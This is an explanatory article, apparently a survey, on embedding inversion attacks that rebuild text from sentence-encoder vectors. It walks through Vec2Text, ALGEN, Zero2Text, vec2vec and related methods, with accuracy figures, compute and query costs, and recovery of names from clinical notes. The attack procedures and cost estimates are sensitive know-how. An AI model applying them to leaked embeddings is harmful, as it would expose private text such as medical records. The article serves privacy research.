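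Their alternative, the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack, uses a language model to write out the sentence. The attacker model is GPT-2, which ordinarily predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Li and colleagues put the target embedding in front of the first token, as though it were a token vector itself. If the embedding has the wrong number of entries, a single trained layer projects it to the right size. Training minimises

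L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | Φ(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

so the model learns to give each token of the original a high probability, given the embedding and the correct tokens before it. During an attack the correct tokens aren't available. The model predicts the first token from the embedding alone, adds it to the input, predicts the second, and continues until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

Li and colleagues attacked five encoders, all with black-box access, using two datasets. PersonaChat contains casual conversations between people who had been assigned personas, and QNLI contains questions and sentences based on Wikipedia articles. For each dataset, they trained the attacker on one part and tested it on another. They also trained both of Song and Raghunathan's black-box attacks for comparison. The ranges in the table cover the five encoders.

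| Measure | PersonaChat | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, multi-label | 0.23–0.37 | 0.06–0.27 |
| Token F1, multi-set | 0.36–0.41 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Token F1, generative | 0.53–0.63 | 0.34–0.37 |
| Names recovered, multi-set | under 0.2% | about 2% |
| Names recovered, generative | 28–56% | 15–18% |
| Exact match, generative | 13–19% | under 1% |

"Names" here means named entities, which also include places, organisations and dates. The attacks differ most in how many names they recover. On QNLI, the generative attack had only a slightly higher F1 than multi-set prediction but recovered at least about seven times as many names.

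The comparison is somewhat unfair to multi-set prediction. Li and colleagues set it to predict ten tokens, the number that worked best in their trials, while QNLI sentences average about 18. The older attacks also sometimes recovered names. On ABCD, a collection of goal-oriented dialogues, multi-set prediction recovered 24% of names and the generative attack recovered 53%.

A fluent language model might also score well by guessing what people usually say. To check this, Li and colleagues gave another GPT-2 the first token of each PersonaChat sentence and the whole preceding conversation, but no embedding. It reached a ROUGE-L of 0.22, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for the attack, so most of the recovered content came from the embedding.

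The attack also required little compute, as training took about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards. It didn't require a pretrained language model either, since all the results above come from a GPT-2 that started with random parameters. Against one encoder, this GPT-2 reconstructed 19% of PersonaChat sentences exactly, compared with 14% for a pretrained GPT-2 of the same size. However, pretraining did help when the attacker model was T5, another language model.

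Results varied a lot with the kind of text. Against a single encoder, F1 was above 0.8 on ABCD and on MultiWOZ, another collection of dialogues. It was 0.18 on short movie-review phrases, where multi-set prediction reached 0.33. Li and colleagues blame the low score on the small training set of about 67,000 sentences. But F1 was still only 0.38 with about a million sentences from a translation dataset. Dialogues in which many people make similar requests are probably easier to reconstruct because the attacker trained on nearly the same sentences.

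### Fresno, Tucson and Mexico City

Li and colleagues say their attack's main weakness is in recovering exact, domain-specific words. QNLI contains 46,567 different named entities, compared with 1,425 in PersonaChat, so the attacker sees many of them only rarely in training. For the question "What was Fresno's population in 2010?", they decoded the embedding from each of the five encoders in two ways, making ten attempts. Most of the reconstructions were questions about the population of some place in 2010, but only three included Fresno. Others had Tucson, Mexico City, Florida or just "the city". For the sentence about the cello, four of the ten attempts got the instrument right, and the rest produced a violin or a clarinet.

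One possible explanation is that the embedding doesn't distinguish Fresno from Tucson. Li and colleagues note that pooling can cause such collisions, and *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), which revisits the attack, makes the same point. But Hara and colleagues' measurements suggest that even near-collisions are uncommon for many encoders trained to produce embeddings.

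The ten attempts also point to a problem with choosing between candidates. The three that named Fresno came from three different encoders, and in each case the other attempt on the same vector got the place wrong. For one encoder, beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and extends the most probable ones, produced Fresno, while random sampling produced "Modestared Skydragon", which isn't a place. For the other two encoders, sampling produced Fresno, while beam search produced Florida or Tucson. In all three cases the attacker had the right answer among its candidates but no good way to recognise it, though a few hand-picked examples can't show how common this is.

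The attacker could have embedded both candidates and compared the results with the target vector. This requires only black-box access, and the right sentence would usually be closer. The generative attack instead chooses each word by its probability given the embedding and the words so far, and it never checks whether the encoder would map the finished sentence to the target vector. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for every later word. Using a larger language model improves the guesses only modestly. When Li and colleagues roughly doubled the size of a pretrained attack model, exact matches against one encoder rose from 14% to 18%.

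Song and Raghunathan's direct white-box search compared the embedding of its guess with the target embedding at every step, but it still failed on BERT. Checking a guess helps little if the search has no good way to find a better one. The generative attack's first guess is often close to the original, with only a word or two wrong. Later in 2023, Morris and colleagues combined the two approaches in Vec2Text, which starts from such a guess and repeatedly re-embeds and corrects it.

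## How does guessing, re-embedding and correcting rebuild the exact text?

Vec2Text treats embedding inversion as a search for the text whose embedding points in the same direction as the target. Morris and colleagues write the problem as

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the target embedding, φ is the encoder, and argmax picks the text x with the highest cosine similarity. If a candidate's similarity is exactly 1, the attacker treats it as the original, assuming that two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

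Finding a good candidate is harder than checking one, because an attacker with black-box access cannot embed every possible text or calculate which change of wording would raise the similarity. Vec2Text therefore uses one trained model to make a first guess and another, the corrector, to improve it.

### The first guess and the corrector

Both models start from T5-base, a language model that reads one sequence and writes another. The first-guess model reads the target embedding and learns to give the original text a high probability, much as in Li and colleagues' attack. T5 expects a sequence of vectors as its input, so a small network first expands the single embedding:

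EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of trained weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The program splits the output, a long list of numbers, into 16 vectors of the size T5 needs.

The corrector has four inputs:

- the target embedding, e
- the embedding of the current guess, ê
- the difference between them, e − ê
- the current guess itself, as a series of token vectors

The corrector separately expands the original text's embedding, the guess's embedding and the difference between them into 16 vectors each. With a guess of 32 tokens, it reads 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors and then writes a complete new text. The difference adds no information, because the corrector already has both embeddings, but including it means the network doesn't have to compute it. If the guess differs from the original only in having "Tucson" instead of "Fresno", the difference between the embeddings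 comes entirely from that swap. The corrector can learn from millions of examples which changes of wording go with which differences.

To create those examples, the attacker runs the first-guess model on the embeddings of auxiliary texts, embeds each guess, and trains the corrector to produce the original. The corrector is therefore trained only on first guesses, but during an attack it also has to correct its own output repeatedly. Morris and colleagues think this works because the first guesses vary so much in quality. Their average similarity to the target was 0.924, but some were much closer and some much further away, so the corrector had already seen nearly correct guesses in training.

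The probability of each new guess is, in principle,

p(xₜ₊₁ | e) = Σ p(xₜ | e) · p(xₜ₊₁ | e, xₜ, φ(xₜ))

where xₜ is the guess at round t and the sum runs over every text that the guess could have been. Nobody can compute that sum, so the attacker follows only a few guesses. The cheapest version is greedy and keeps one guess per round.

The more thorough version, sequence-level beam search, keeps b guesses per round. The corrector generates b corrections of each guess, and the attacker embeds all b² corrections and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. With b = 8, that is 64 candidates per round. Unlike ordinary beam search, this method ranks whole texts by how similar their embeddings are to the target, a check that Li and colleagues' attack did not include.

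### One sentence, three corrections

Morris and colleagues show each stage of one successful reconstruction. The original sentence gives the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German artist. All four guesses got the name and country right.

| Text | Birth details | Description | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 in Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | |
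| First guess | 11 August 1974 in Erlangen | an artist | 0.85 |
| After 1 correction | b. 18 August 1954 in Egeland | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After 2 corrections | 25 August 1954 in Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After 3 corrections | 25 August, 1954 in Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The second guess has the wrong day and the wrong town, yet its similarity is 0.99. The third is missing only a comma after "August", and its similarity is still below 1. An attacker can therefore tell a perfect reconstruction from a nearly perfect one, but a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the facts are right.

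Greedy correction sometimes gets stuck. In an example from the attack's published code, *vec2text*, the original text is "Jack Morris is a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York City" and the encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The first guess leaves out "Jack" and has "Cornell University". After 20 greedy rounds, the text includes "Jack" but describes Morris as a student "in tech at Cornell University". Beam search with b = 4 recovers the sentence exactly in the same number of rounds. A greedy search stalls when the corrector's one new attempt is no closer to the target than the current text, while a beam search can continue from other candidates.

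### How much each part contributes

Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text to recover text from the embeddings of GTR-base, a search encoder that anyone can download. They used five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, or about 25 words, and tested the attack on other passages from the same collection. For ada-002, which outsiders can only query, they trained one version on web passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128, all from MS MARCO, a collection used to test search engines. The table gives the 2023 results as exact match, with BLEU in brackets.

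| Stage | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, 32 tokens | ada-002, 81 tokens on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0% (32) | 0% (26) | 0.6% (17) |
| 1 round | 0% (51) | 5.2% (44) | 1.4% (30) |
| 50 rounds, greedy | 40.6% (85) | 14.8% (62) | 3.4% (44) |
| 50 rounds, beam search | 92.0% (97) | 60.9% (83) | 8.0% (55) |

Morris and colleagues also tested two previously published attacks on the Wikipedia passages, and neither recovered any passage exactly. Song and Raghunathan's word-set method had a token F1 of 0.51 and Li and colleagues' GPT-2 attack had 0.47, compared with 0.67 for Vec2Text's first guess and 0.99 for its final output. Li and colleagues had reconstructed up to 19% of casual chat messages exactly, so their attack seems to depend heavily on the text being short and predictable.

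The similarity check helps little without a corrector. When Morris and colleagues had the first-guess model produce many candidates and chose the one whose embedding was closest to the target, they recovered at most 1% of the Wikipedia passages exactly. With texts this long, the original is almost never among the candidates.

After 50 greedy rounds, a corrector that couldn't see the embedding of its own guess had recovered 4.2% of passages, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. It could still edit the text, but it had no information about how far off its last attempt was, and it soon stopped improving.

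The starting text hardly affects the result. After 20 rounds, the exact-match rate was 51.6% starting from the real first guess, 52.0% from an irrelevant sentence about a motorcycle, 50.0% from random tokens and 49.8% from the word "the" repeated 32 times. The first-guess model is therefore useful mainly in training, where it supplies the flawed texts that the corrector learns to repair.

These tests put greedy exact match at about 52%, while the main results put it at about 40% for what appears to be the same setting. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the released model and got 59.1%. Their BLEU score was close to the original, 84.6 against 85.4, so the two sets of reconstructions were probably of similar quality and differed in how many contained a small error. The greedy figure is best read as roughly half. The beam search result is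 more reliable, since the rerun got 94.0% and the original got 92.0%.

Vec2Text also recovers some words that weren't in its training data, probably because the data did contain the tokens that make them up. This would help it recover rare surnames. Common words are still easier on the whole, but the reconstructions often get brackets and dashes wrong even though these appear frequently in the training data.

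### Longer texts from other sources

For ada-002, exact match fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81. Some of that fall is unavoidable because a longer text has more chances for a mistake. If token errors were independent, 60.9% at 32 tokens would mean an error rate of about 1.5% per token, and that rate would leave about 28% of 81-token passages without an error. The actual 8.0% implies a rate of about 3.1%, so each token was also harder to recover in the longer passages. The comparison is rough, because real errors tend to cluster and the two figures come from separately trained models.

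Even so, token F1 on the longer passages was 0.84. Someone reading these reconstructions would usually learn what the passage was about and much of what it said, but couldn't rely on any particular detail.

Morris and colleagues then tried the attack on BEIR, a set of search benchmarks with many kinds of text. They list results for 19 datasets, including MS MARCO, on which the attack had trained. A selection, in order of length:

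| Dataset | Average tokens | BLEU, first guess | BLEU, Vec2Text | Token F1, Vec2Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 16 | 36 | 96 | 0.99 |
| Signal-1M (tweets) | 24 | 13 | 81 | 0.93 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72 | 16 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 11 | 33 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 95 | 15 | 47 | 0.79 |
| FiQA (financial posts) | 104 | 7 | 22 | 0.64 |
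| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 128 | 6 | 26 | 0.65 |
| TREC-News (news articles) | 128 | 5 | 15 | 0.52 |

The attack reconstructed 66% of the Quora questions exactly. Scores fall as texts get longer, but length isn't the only influence. Natural Questions and HotpotQA both consist of Wikipedia text and have the same average length, yet the BLEU score is 33 for Natural Questions and 47 for HotpotQA. HotpotQA uses the opening paragraphs of articles, which may be easier to reconstruct because they tend to follow a pattern. At 128 tokens, the medical texts scored well above the news articles.

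News articles are usually much longer than 128 tokens, so an average of 128 indicates that the test used only the beginning of each one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test longer texts, although many encoders accept thousands of tokens. The title of their paper, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, fairly describes their results for a sentence or two. But on the datasets averaging more than 100 tokens, the 2023 attack recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words, often in the wrong order.

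Seputis and colleagues worked out from the code and logs that the BEIR results came from small samples of between 90 and 200 texts per dataset, using the 128-token ada-002 model with b = 8 and 50 rounds. When they used 200 texts per dataset, their BLEU scores matched the original ones for Quora and MS MARCO, but their score for Natural Questions was only 15, compared with 33 originally. They suspect that the original experiments used a version of the model with more training than the one available for download.

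### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. They embedded the first 32 tokens of each note with GTR-base and kept only notes with at least one name.

| Recovered | First guess | Vec2Text |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 40% | 94% |
| Last names | 28% | 95% |
| Full names | 11% | 89% |
| Whole note, exactly | 0% | 26% |

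The names did not belong to real patients, because MIMIC-III is de-identified and has placeholders where the names used to be. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) filled the placeholders with first names and surnames drawn at random from American government lists. Morris and colleagues used this version of the dataset.

Random names make this a better test of what the embedding holds. Nothing in a note about breathing difficulties suggests that the patient is called Arntson, and no language model could have memorised the connection from elsewhere. When Vec2Text recovers such a name, the information must have come from the embedding, which is good evidence that a 768-number vector can hold an arbitrary name along with the surrounding medical content.

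Morris and colleagues tested only notes with a name near the start, so the 89% figure doesn't apply to hospital notes in general. Lehman and colleagues found that only 10.2% of the notes they studied mentioned the patient's first or last name.

The names may also have been unusually easy to find. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) prepared two versions of the notes for *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes*, according to the data release. One has names only where the placeholders were, and the other has the patient's name in front of every sentence. Morris and colleagues don't specify which they used, but the one note they print begins with a full name. In the second version, the name would always be in the same prominent place and could appear more than once within 32 tokens.

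That printed note concerns an infant, Rhona Arntson, who "remains orally intubated". The reconstruction has "Rhona Arpson" and "remains intubated orally", with some of the abbreviations garbled. It counts as a failure on surname, full name and exact match, yet anyone with a list of the ward's patients could identify the child and learn about the breathing tube. In other ways, the scores may overstate how well the attack works. Vec2Text was best at recovering general medical terms in the notes, such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific descriptions such as "hypoxic", which are more likely to be sensitive.

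Lehman and colleagues originally created the notes to test whether a BERT model trained on hospital records would reveal which patients had which conditions. Their simple attacks did no better than ranking conditions by how common they were. They had only the model's parameters, which reflect more than a million notes at once. Vec2Text has a separate vector for each note, and in these experiments those vectors revealed far more.

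### What the attack costs and requires

An attacker has to train Vec2Text separately for each encoder. Morris and colleagues' slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics cards. According to the *vec2text* instructions, the ada-002 embeddings of all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages take up 54 gigabytes, and producing the first guesses can take a few days on a single card. Elaasar and Lopes, who adapted the attack to newer commercial encoders, used about 773 hours of graphics-card time for three encoders, most of it for the correctors. A small research group can manage this much computation, and the attacker trains only once per encoder, since the trained models work on any number of its vectors. For ada-002 an attacker could skip the training, because Morris and colleagues released their 128-token model.

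The attack also requires access to the same encoder throughout, because every round embeds new guesses. With b = 8, 50 rounds on a 32-token text mean up to 50 × 64 = 3,200 guesses, or about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page now describes the encoder as an older model and lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens, so a thorough attack on one text would cost about a cent in queries. Attacking a million stored texts would cost about $10,000 with beam search and $160 with greedy correction. An attacker with a large stolen database could run greedy correction on everything and save beam search for the vectors that look interesting.

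Seputis and colleagues varied both the number of rounds and the beam width, and found that adding rounds tends to help more than widening the beam when time is short. Morris and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also train an imitation of the encoder and query that instead. This would reduce queries to the real encoder, which matters if its owner can cut off access or limits how many texts a customer may submit.

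Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, which are hard to get for a private encoder. Later attacks don't need these pairs. Vec2Text also works better when the attacker knows roughly how long the target texts are. When Seputis and colleagues tested the ada-002 model made for 128-token texts on web passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered only 4.8% exactly, while the model made for 32-token texts had recovered 60.9%.

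The collision assumption held up well. Among 1,000 reconstructed passages, Morris and colleagues found very few with a high embedding similarity to the target but a low BLEU score. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024), Morris writes that the team never observed two texts with the same embedding. They were most likely to notice such a pair among short passages, where the search often reached a similarity of 1. A fixed-length vector can encode only a limited amount of text, and Morris leaves open where that limit lies.

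Finally, the 2023 attack relies on the stored vector being exactly what the encoder produced. Adding a small amount of random noise defeated it, but Morris and colleagues had trained it only on clean embeddings and caution that an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better.

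## What can an attacker do with little or no access to the embedding model?

Many attackers can't get the training pairs and repeated queries that Vec2Text needs, but later attacks manage with less. The attacks in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* and *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) need only a few leaked pairs. ZSInvert (2025) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) use no leaked pairs but do query the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which works from the target vectors alone, and *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) greatly reduced the computation it needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) doesn't recover text, but it shows how to find out which encoder a search system uses.

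| Attack | Queries to the victim encoder | Leaked pairs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions for training, then up to thousands per text | None | Days of computing on graphics cards |
| ZSInvert | Throughout each attack | None | A language model |
| Zero2Text | Throughout each attack | None | A language model and a second encoder |
| Transferable attack | None | 500 to 16,000 in tests | A second encoder and public texts |
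| ALGEN | None | 1 to 1,000 in tests | A second encoder and public texts |
| vec2vec | None | None | A second encoder and at least about 50,000 vectors from the victim encoder |
| mini-vec2vec | None | None | A second encoder and about 26,000 vectors from the victim encoder |
| Embedding inference | Searches only, with no vectors returned | None | The searchable documents and a list of candidate encoders |

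The attacks that need less access recover much less text. Most scores below are ROUGE-L, where 0.22 corresponds to two words out of nine in the right order.

### Copying the encoder from leaked pairs

The transferable attack replaces the hidden encoder with a surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker can query freely. The surrogate consists of a public encoder followed by a single linear layer, called an adapter. Only the adapter needs training, so a few thousand leaked pairs can be enough. For a batch of N leaked texts, training minimises

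L = MSE(E_P, E_S) + (1/N²) ‖Q_P − Q_S‖²

The first term is the mean squared error between E_P, the victim encoder's embeddings of the texts, and E_S, the surrogate's embeddings. Q_P and Q_S contain the cosine similarities between every pair of texts in the batch for the victim encoder and the surrogate respectively, so the second term penalises the surrogate for placing two texts closer together or further apart than the victim encoder does.

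The attacker then embeds many public texts with the surrogate and trains a text generator on the results, much as Li and colleagues did with real embeddings. The surrogate's vectors still differ slightly from the real ones, which could make the generator less accurate. To reduce the difference, the attacker also trains a discriminator, a network that classifies vectors as surrogate or real, and adjusts the surrogate to make its vectors harder to classify correctly. This step raised ROUGE-L from 0.13 to 0.14 with 500 leaked pairs but did not improve it with 8,000.

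With 8,000 pairs from OpenAI's ada-002, the attack scored 0.22 on QNLI, 0.20 on movie reviews and 0.13 on news, compared with 0.14, 0.11 and 0.06 for Li and colleagues' attack trained on the same pairs. The choice of public encoder hardly mattered, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which encoder the victim uses. With 16,000 leaked pairs, the attack did about as well as a version that used the real encoder to embed the public texts, so a better surrogate would have helped little by then.

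The attack did far better on clinical notes. The researchers took the first sentence of each note in MIMIC-III and assumed that 4,000 had leaked. They recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases, compared with 8% and 19% for Li and colleagues' attack. They also recovered 99% of patients' sexes, but that figure shows little because the older attack recovered 95%.

These results need some caution because some of the test sentences, or near copies of them, may also have been in the leaked set. The printed reconstructions copy whole sentences almost perfectly, including rare abbreviations, but each differs from the original by one or two words, such as "past" for "history", "different" for "altered" or "worsening" for "increasing". The researchers enlarged the leaked set by having a language model produce variants of its texts, with a prompt that limited changes to two words, so the errors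 could come from those variants. A real leak could contain such copies too, since hospital staff often reuse wording, but the attack would probably do worse on sentences unlike any it had seen.

### ALGEN: a linear map between two encoders

In ALGEN, the attacker translates the victim's embeddings into those of an encoder that the attacker already knows how to invert:

1. Train a text generator on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder. Chen and colleagues used 150,000 public texts, and training took three hours on one graphics card.
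2. Embed the leaked texts with the same encoder, so that each text has two vectors, one from the victim and one from the attacker.
3. Fit a linear map W from the victim's vectors to the attacker's.
4. Multiply each target embedding by W and give the result to the generator.

The map minimises the squared error Σ‖e_A − e_V W‖² over the leaked texts, where e_V is a text's embedding from the victim encoder and e_A its embedding from the attacker's. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a solution in one step:

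W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

The tables E_V and E_A each have one row per leaked text. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but the attacker also needs the texts to compute E_A.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six encoders, two of them OpenAI's.

| Input to the generator | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.07 |
| Target vectors, map fitted to 1 pair | about 0.10 |
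| Target vectors, map fitted to 30 pairs | over 0.20 |
| Target vectors, map fitted to 1,000 pairs | 0.38–0.46 |
| The attacker's own embeddings, no map | 0.54 |

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 0.41 on both OpenAI encoders. Vec2Text, trained on the same number, stayed below 0.20. The last row shows the highest score ALGEN could reach with a perfect map, so the generator causes much of the remaining error.

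Chen and colleagues say that a single pair is enough for a partially successful attack, but the mathematics suggests that it recovers almost nothing about the target. When there are fewer pairs than numbers in a vector, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist and many maps fit the pairs exactly. The usual remedy, the Moore–Penrose inverse, picks the smallest of these maps. With one leaked text, whose two vectors are v and a, that map turns any target x into

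xW = (x · v / |v|²) a

The result is always a multiple of a, so the generator gets the same vector, apart from its length, whatever the target text was. The score of 0.10 probably comes from common words that appear in most texts. With 30 pairs, every translated vector is a mixture of 30 known ones, which can convey a topic but not much more.

Even with 1,000 pairs, the attack missed most specific facts. The F1 score was between 0.20 and 0.24 for named entities and at most 0.15 for dates. ROUGE-L fell to between 0.15 and 0.22 when the generator had trained on general web text but the targets were search-engine passages. When Kim and colleagues also drew the leaked pairs from a different collection than the targets, the attack scored between 0.14 and 0.16, about twice the score for random vectors.

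ROUGE-L can understate what an attacker learns from texts in other languages. Given the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon, ALGEN returned "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two share almost no words, but an English-speaking attacker would find the English output more useful than the original French.

### Searching with a language model

ZSInvert checks its guesses the same way Vec2Text does but needs no trained corrector. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a general-purpose language model writes a rough candidate from an open-ended prompt, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it. A modified beam search keeps the versions whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target. The attacker can use the same language model against any encoder that accepts queries. However, the language model lacks the corrector's training,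 so it depends more on trial and error. ZSInvert is better suited to learning what a text is about than to restoring its exact words.

Zero2Text builds the text one token at a time and tries to save queries by predicting what the victim encoder would return. Each step works as follows:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposes several ways to continue each partial sentence. The attacker drops proposals that are too similar to one another.
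2. The attacker embeds the extended sentences with a local encoder and multiplies the results by a linear map W, which gives estimates of the victim's embeddings.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising sentences to the victim encoder, and fewer of them at each step.
4. Each real embedding that comes back makes a new pair, and the attacker refits W to all the pairs collected so far.
5. The attacker scores all the sentences again with the improved map, keeps the best few and moves on to the next token.

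In the first step there is no map yet, so the attacker makes three times the usual number of queries. The refitting uses ridge regression:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ Eᵀ Ẽ

E holds the local embeddings of the queried sentences, Ẽ holds the victim's, and I is the identity matrix. This is ALGEN's formula with the map reversed, so that it goes from the attacker's encoder to the victim's, and with an added term λI. That term penalises large entries in W and ensures that a solution exists even with very few pairs. Unlike ALGEN's map, this one only needs to be accurate for sentences like the ones under consideration, and the attacker fits a new one for each target.

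The score for a candidate combines two considerations:

S = Z(y) + c × Z(cos)

Here y is the language model's score for how likely the new token is, cos is the similarity between the candidate's estimated embedding and the target, and Z puts the two on a common scale. The weight c is the average similarity between the map's estimates and the real embeddings of the sentences just queried. When the estimates are poor, c is low and the search relies more on the language model's score.

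Kim and colleagues compared Zero2Text with three earlier attacks, each of which got 1,000 pairs of general web text. The targets were 200 passages from MS MARCO and 200 texts from PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature. The table shows the results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the target and the reconstruction.

| Attack | ROUGE-L, MS MARCO | ROUGE-L, PubMed | Similarity, MS MARCO | Similarity, PubMed |
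|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Text | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ALGEN | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Vec2Text | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Transferable attack | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Zero2Text did as well on biomedical texts as on general ones. This is its main advantage, because an attacker often won't know what the stolen texts are about and so can't collect suitable training data. However, the comparison is weak evidence of how Vec2Text performs with its usual training on millions of pairs. An attacker who can make that many queries should still prefer Vec2Text. Zero2Text also has to query the encoder again for every target, while ALGEN and the transferable attack need no queries once the attacker has the pairs.

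A ROUGE-L of 0.26 still means a rough reconstruction. One likely reason is that Zero2Text compares the embedding of an unfinished sentence with that of a complete text, and the two can be far apart even if every word so far is right. It also can't change an early word, except by switching to another of the sentences it has kept.

### Translating vectors without any pairs

vec2vec is for an attacker who has a large collection of vectors and can't query the encoder that produced them. Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the documents are text and which language they are in, and has some other encoder to use freely. The attacker embeds unrelated texts with this known encoder and trains a translator between the two collections of vectors. No text needs to appear in both.

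The translator has a separate input and output network for each encoder, with a shared network in between. It translates from the victim's vectors to the known encoder's (F₁) and back (F₂). Since there are no correct translations to learn from, training relies on several indirect requirements.

An adversarial loss makes the translated vectors look realistic. As in the transferable attack, discriminators learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. This loss alone doesn't ensure that the translation preserves meaning. If the collections contain as many texts about cooking as about football, a translator could swap the two subjects and the translated vectors might still look realistic as a group.

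A cycle-consistency loss requires a vector to return to its starting point after a translation there and back:

L = ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

Here x is one of the victim's vectors, y is one of the known encoder's, and training averages the loss over many of each. The loss discourages the translator from mapping many different texts to the same vector, because translating back could not then recover the originals. But it doesn't penalize a translator that swaps texts about cooking with texts about football, because translating back reverses the swap.

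Another loss therefore requires translation to preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors. If texts about cooking are closer to texts about gardening than to texts about football in one space, the same should be true in the other. A final loss requires a vector to stay the same when it passes through the shared network and back into its own space. When Jha and colleagues removed the cycle-consistency loss, the similarity loss or the discriminators on the shared network, translation from GTE to GTR failed completely.

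### How good are the translations?

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating the embeddings of 8,192 texts and checking whether each result was closer to the same text's real embedding in the known space than to any other text's. Of the five encoders they used, GTE, E5 and Stella are based on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. Between encoders with different base models, vec2vec found the right match for 82% to 100% of texts, compared with about 0% without translation. Among the three BERT encoders, the untranslated embeddings already matched 99% to 100% of the time, so the high scores for those pairs are not evidence that vec2vec works.

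Jha and colleagues also report cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 between the translations and the real embeddings, but these scores are a poor guide. For one pair of encoders, a comparison method that almost never found the right match scored 0.85, against 0.87 for vec2vec. The likely reason, which Dar points out, is that all the vectors from an encoder share a large common component, so two vectors can be quite similar even if their texts have nothing in common.

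The matches were much worse for medical records. Jha and colleagues had trained the translators on Natural Questions, which consists of search queries and Wikipedia text. Between encoders with different base models, they found the right match for 53% to 100% of tweets, among 800 candidates, and for 1% to 60% of medical records, among 8,192 candidates. In half of the cases, the figure for medical records was 12% or less.

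Even this test was easier than a real attack on a hospital would be. Jha and colleagues used the victim encoder's embeddings of Natural Questions text to train the translators. An attacker who had stolen only medical vectors would have to train on those, and would need other texts similar enough to the medical records for training to align the two sets of embeddings.

Jha and colleagues then tried to extract information from the translated vectors in two ways. In the first, they embedded a list of labels with the known encoder and picked the labels nearest to each translated vector. For tweets, the nearest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the known encoder's own embeddings of the tweets. For medical records, they took the ten nearest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient. When the vectors were translated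 between encoders with different base models, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records. When a single encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions, with no translation, they succeeded for 76% to 100%.

Among the three BERT encoders, vec2vec made the medical results worse in all six cases. The attack succeeded for 40% to 98% of records with untranslated vectors and 36% to 90% with translated ones. An attacker therefore has reason to try a few related public encoders before training a translator.

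The second way was to run ZSInvert on the translated vectors. For the best pairs of encoders, it extracted information from 80% of a sample of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and 67% of a sample of 50 tweets. The definition of success was generous, because a language model judged only whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" from the original. For one email about an expense report, ZSInvert produced a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement", and for one about trades addressed to John, it produced "future transactions may await John G". Such results could help someone find emails on a particular subject, but they are far less accurate than the text Vec2Text can recover.

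vec2vec is also hard to train. Of 15 attempts to train a translator between encoders with different base models, only three reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts. An attacker would have to recognise a good attempt without a set of correct matches to check it against. Each full training run usually took between one and seven days on a graphics card, and the one involving a large recent encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, took 20 days. The attack also needs many vectors. In one test, the translator found the right match for 81% of texts after training on 50,000 vectors from the victim encoder, but for only 1% with 10,000.

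### A simpler method and the idea of a shared geometry

mini-vec2vec removes most of the training difficulties. Dar assumed that a translation between encoders could be close to a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, and looked for landmarks that would reveal it.

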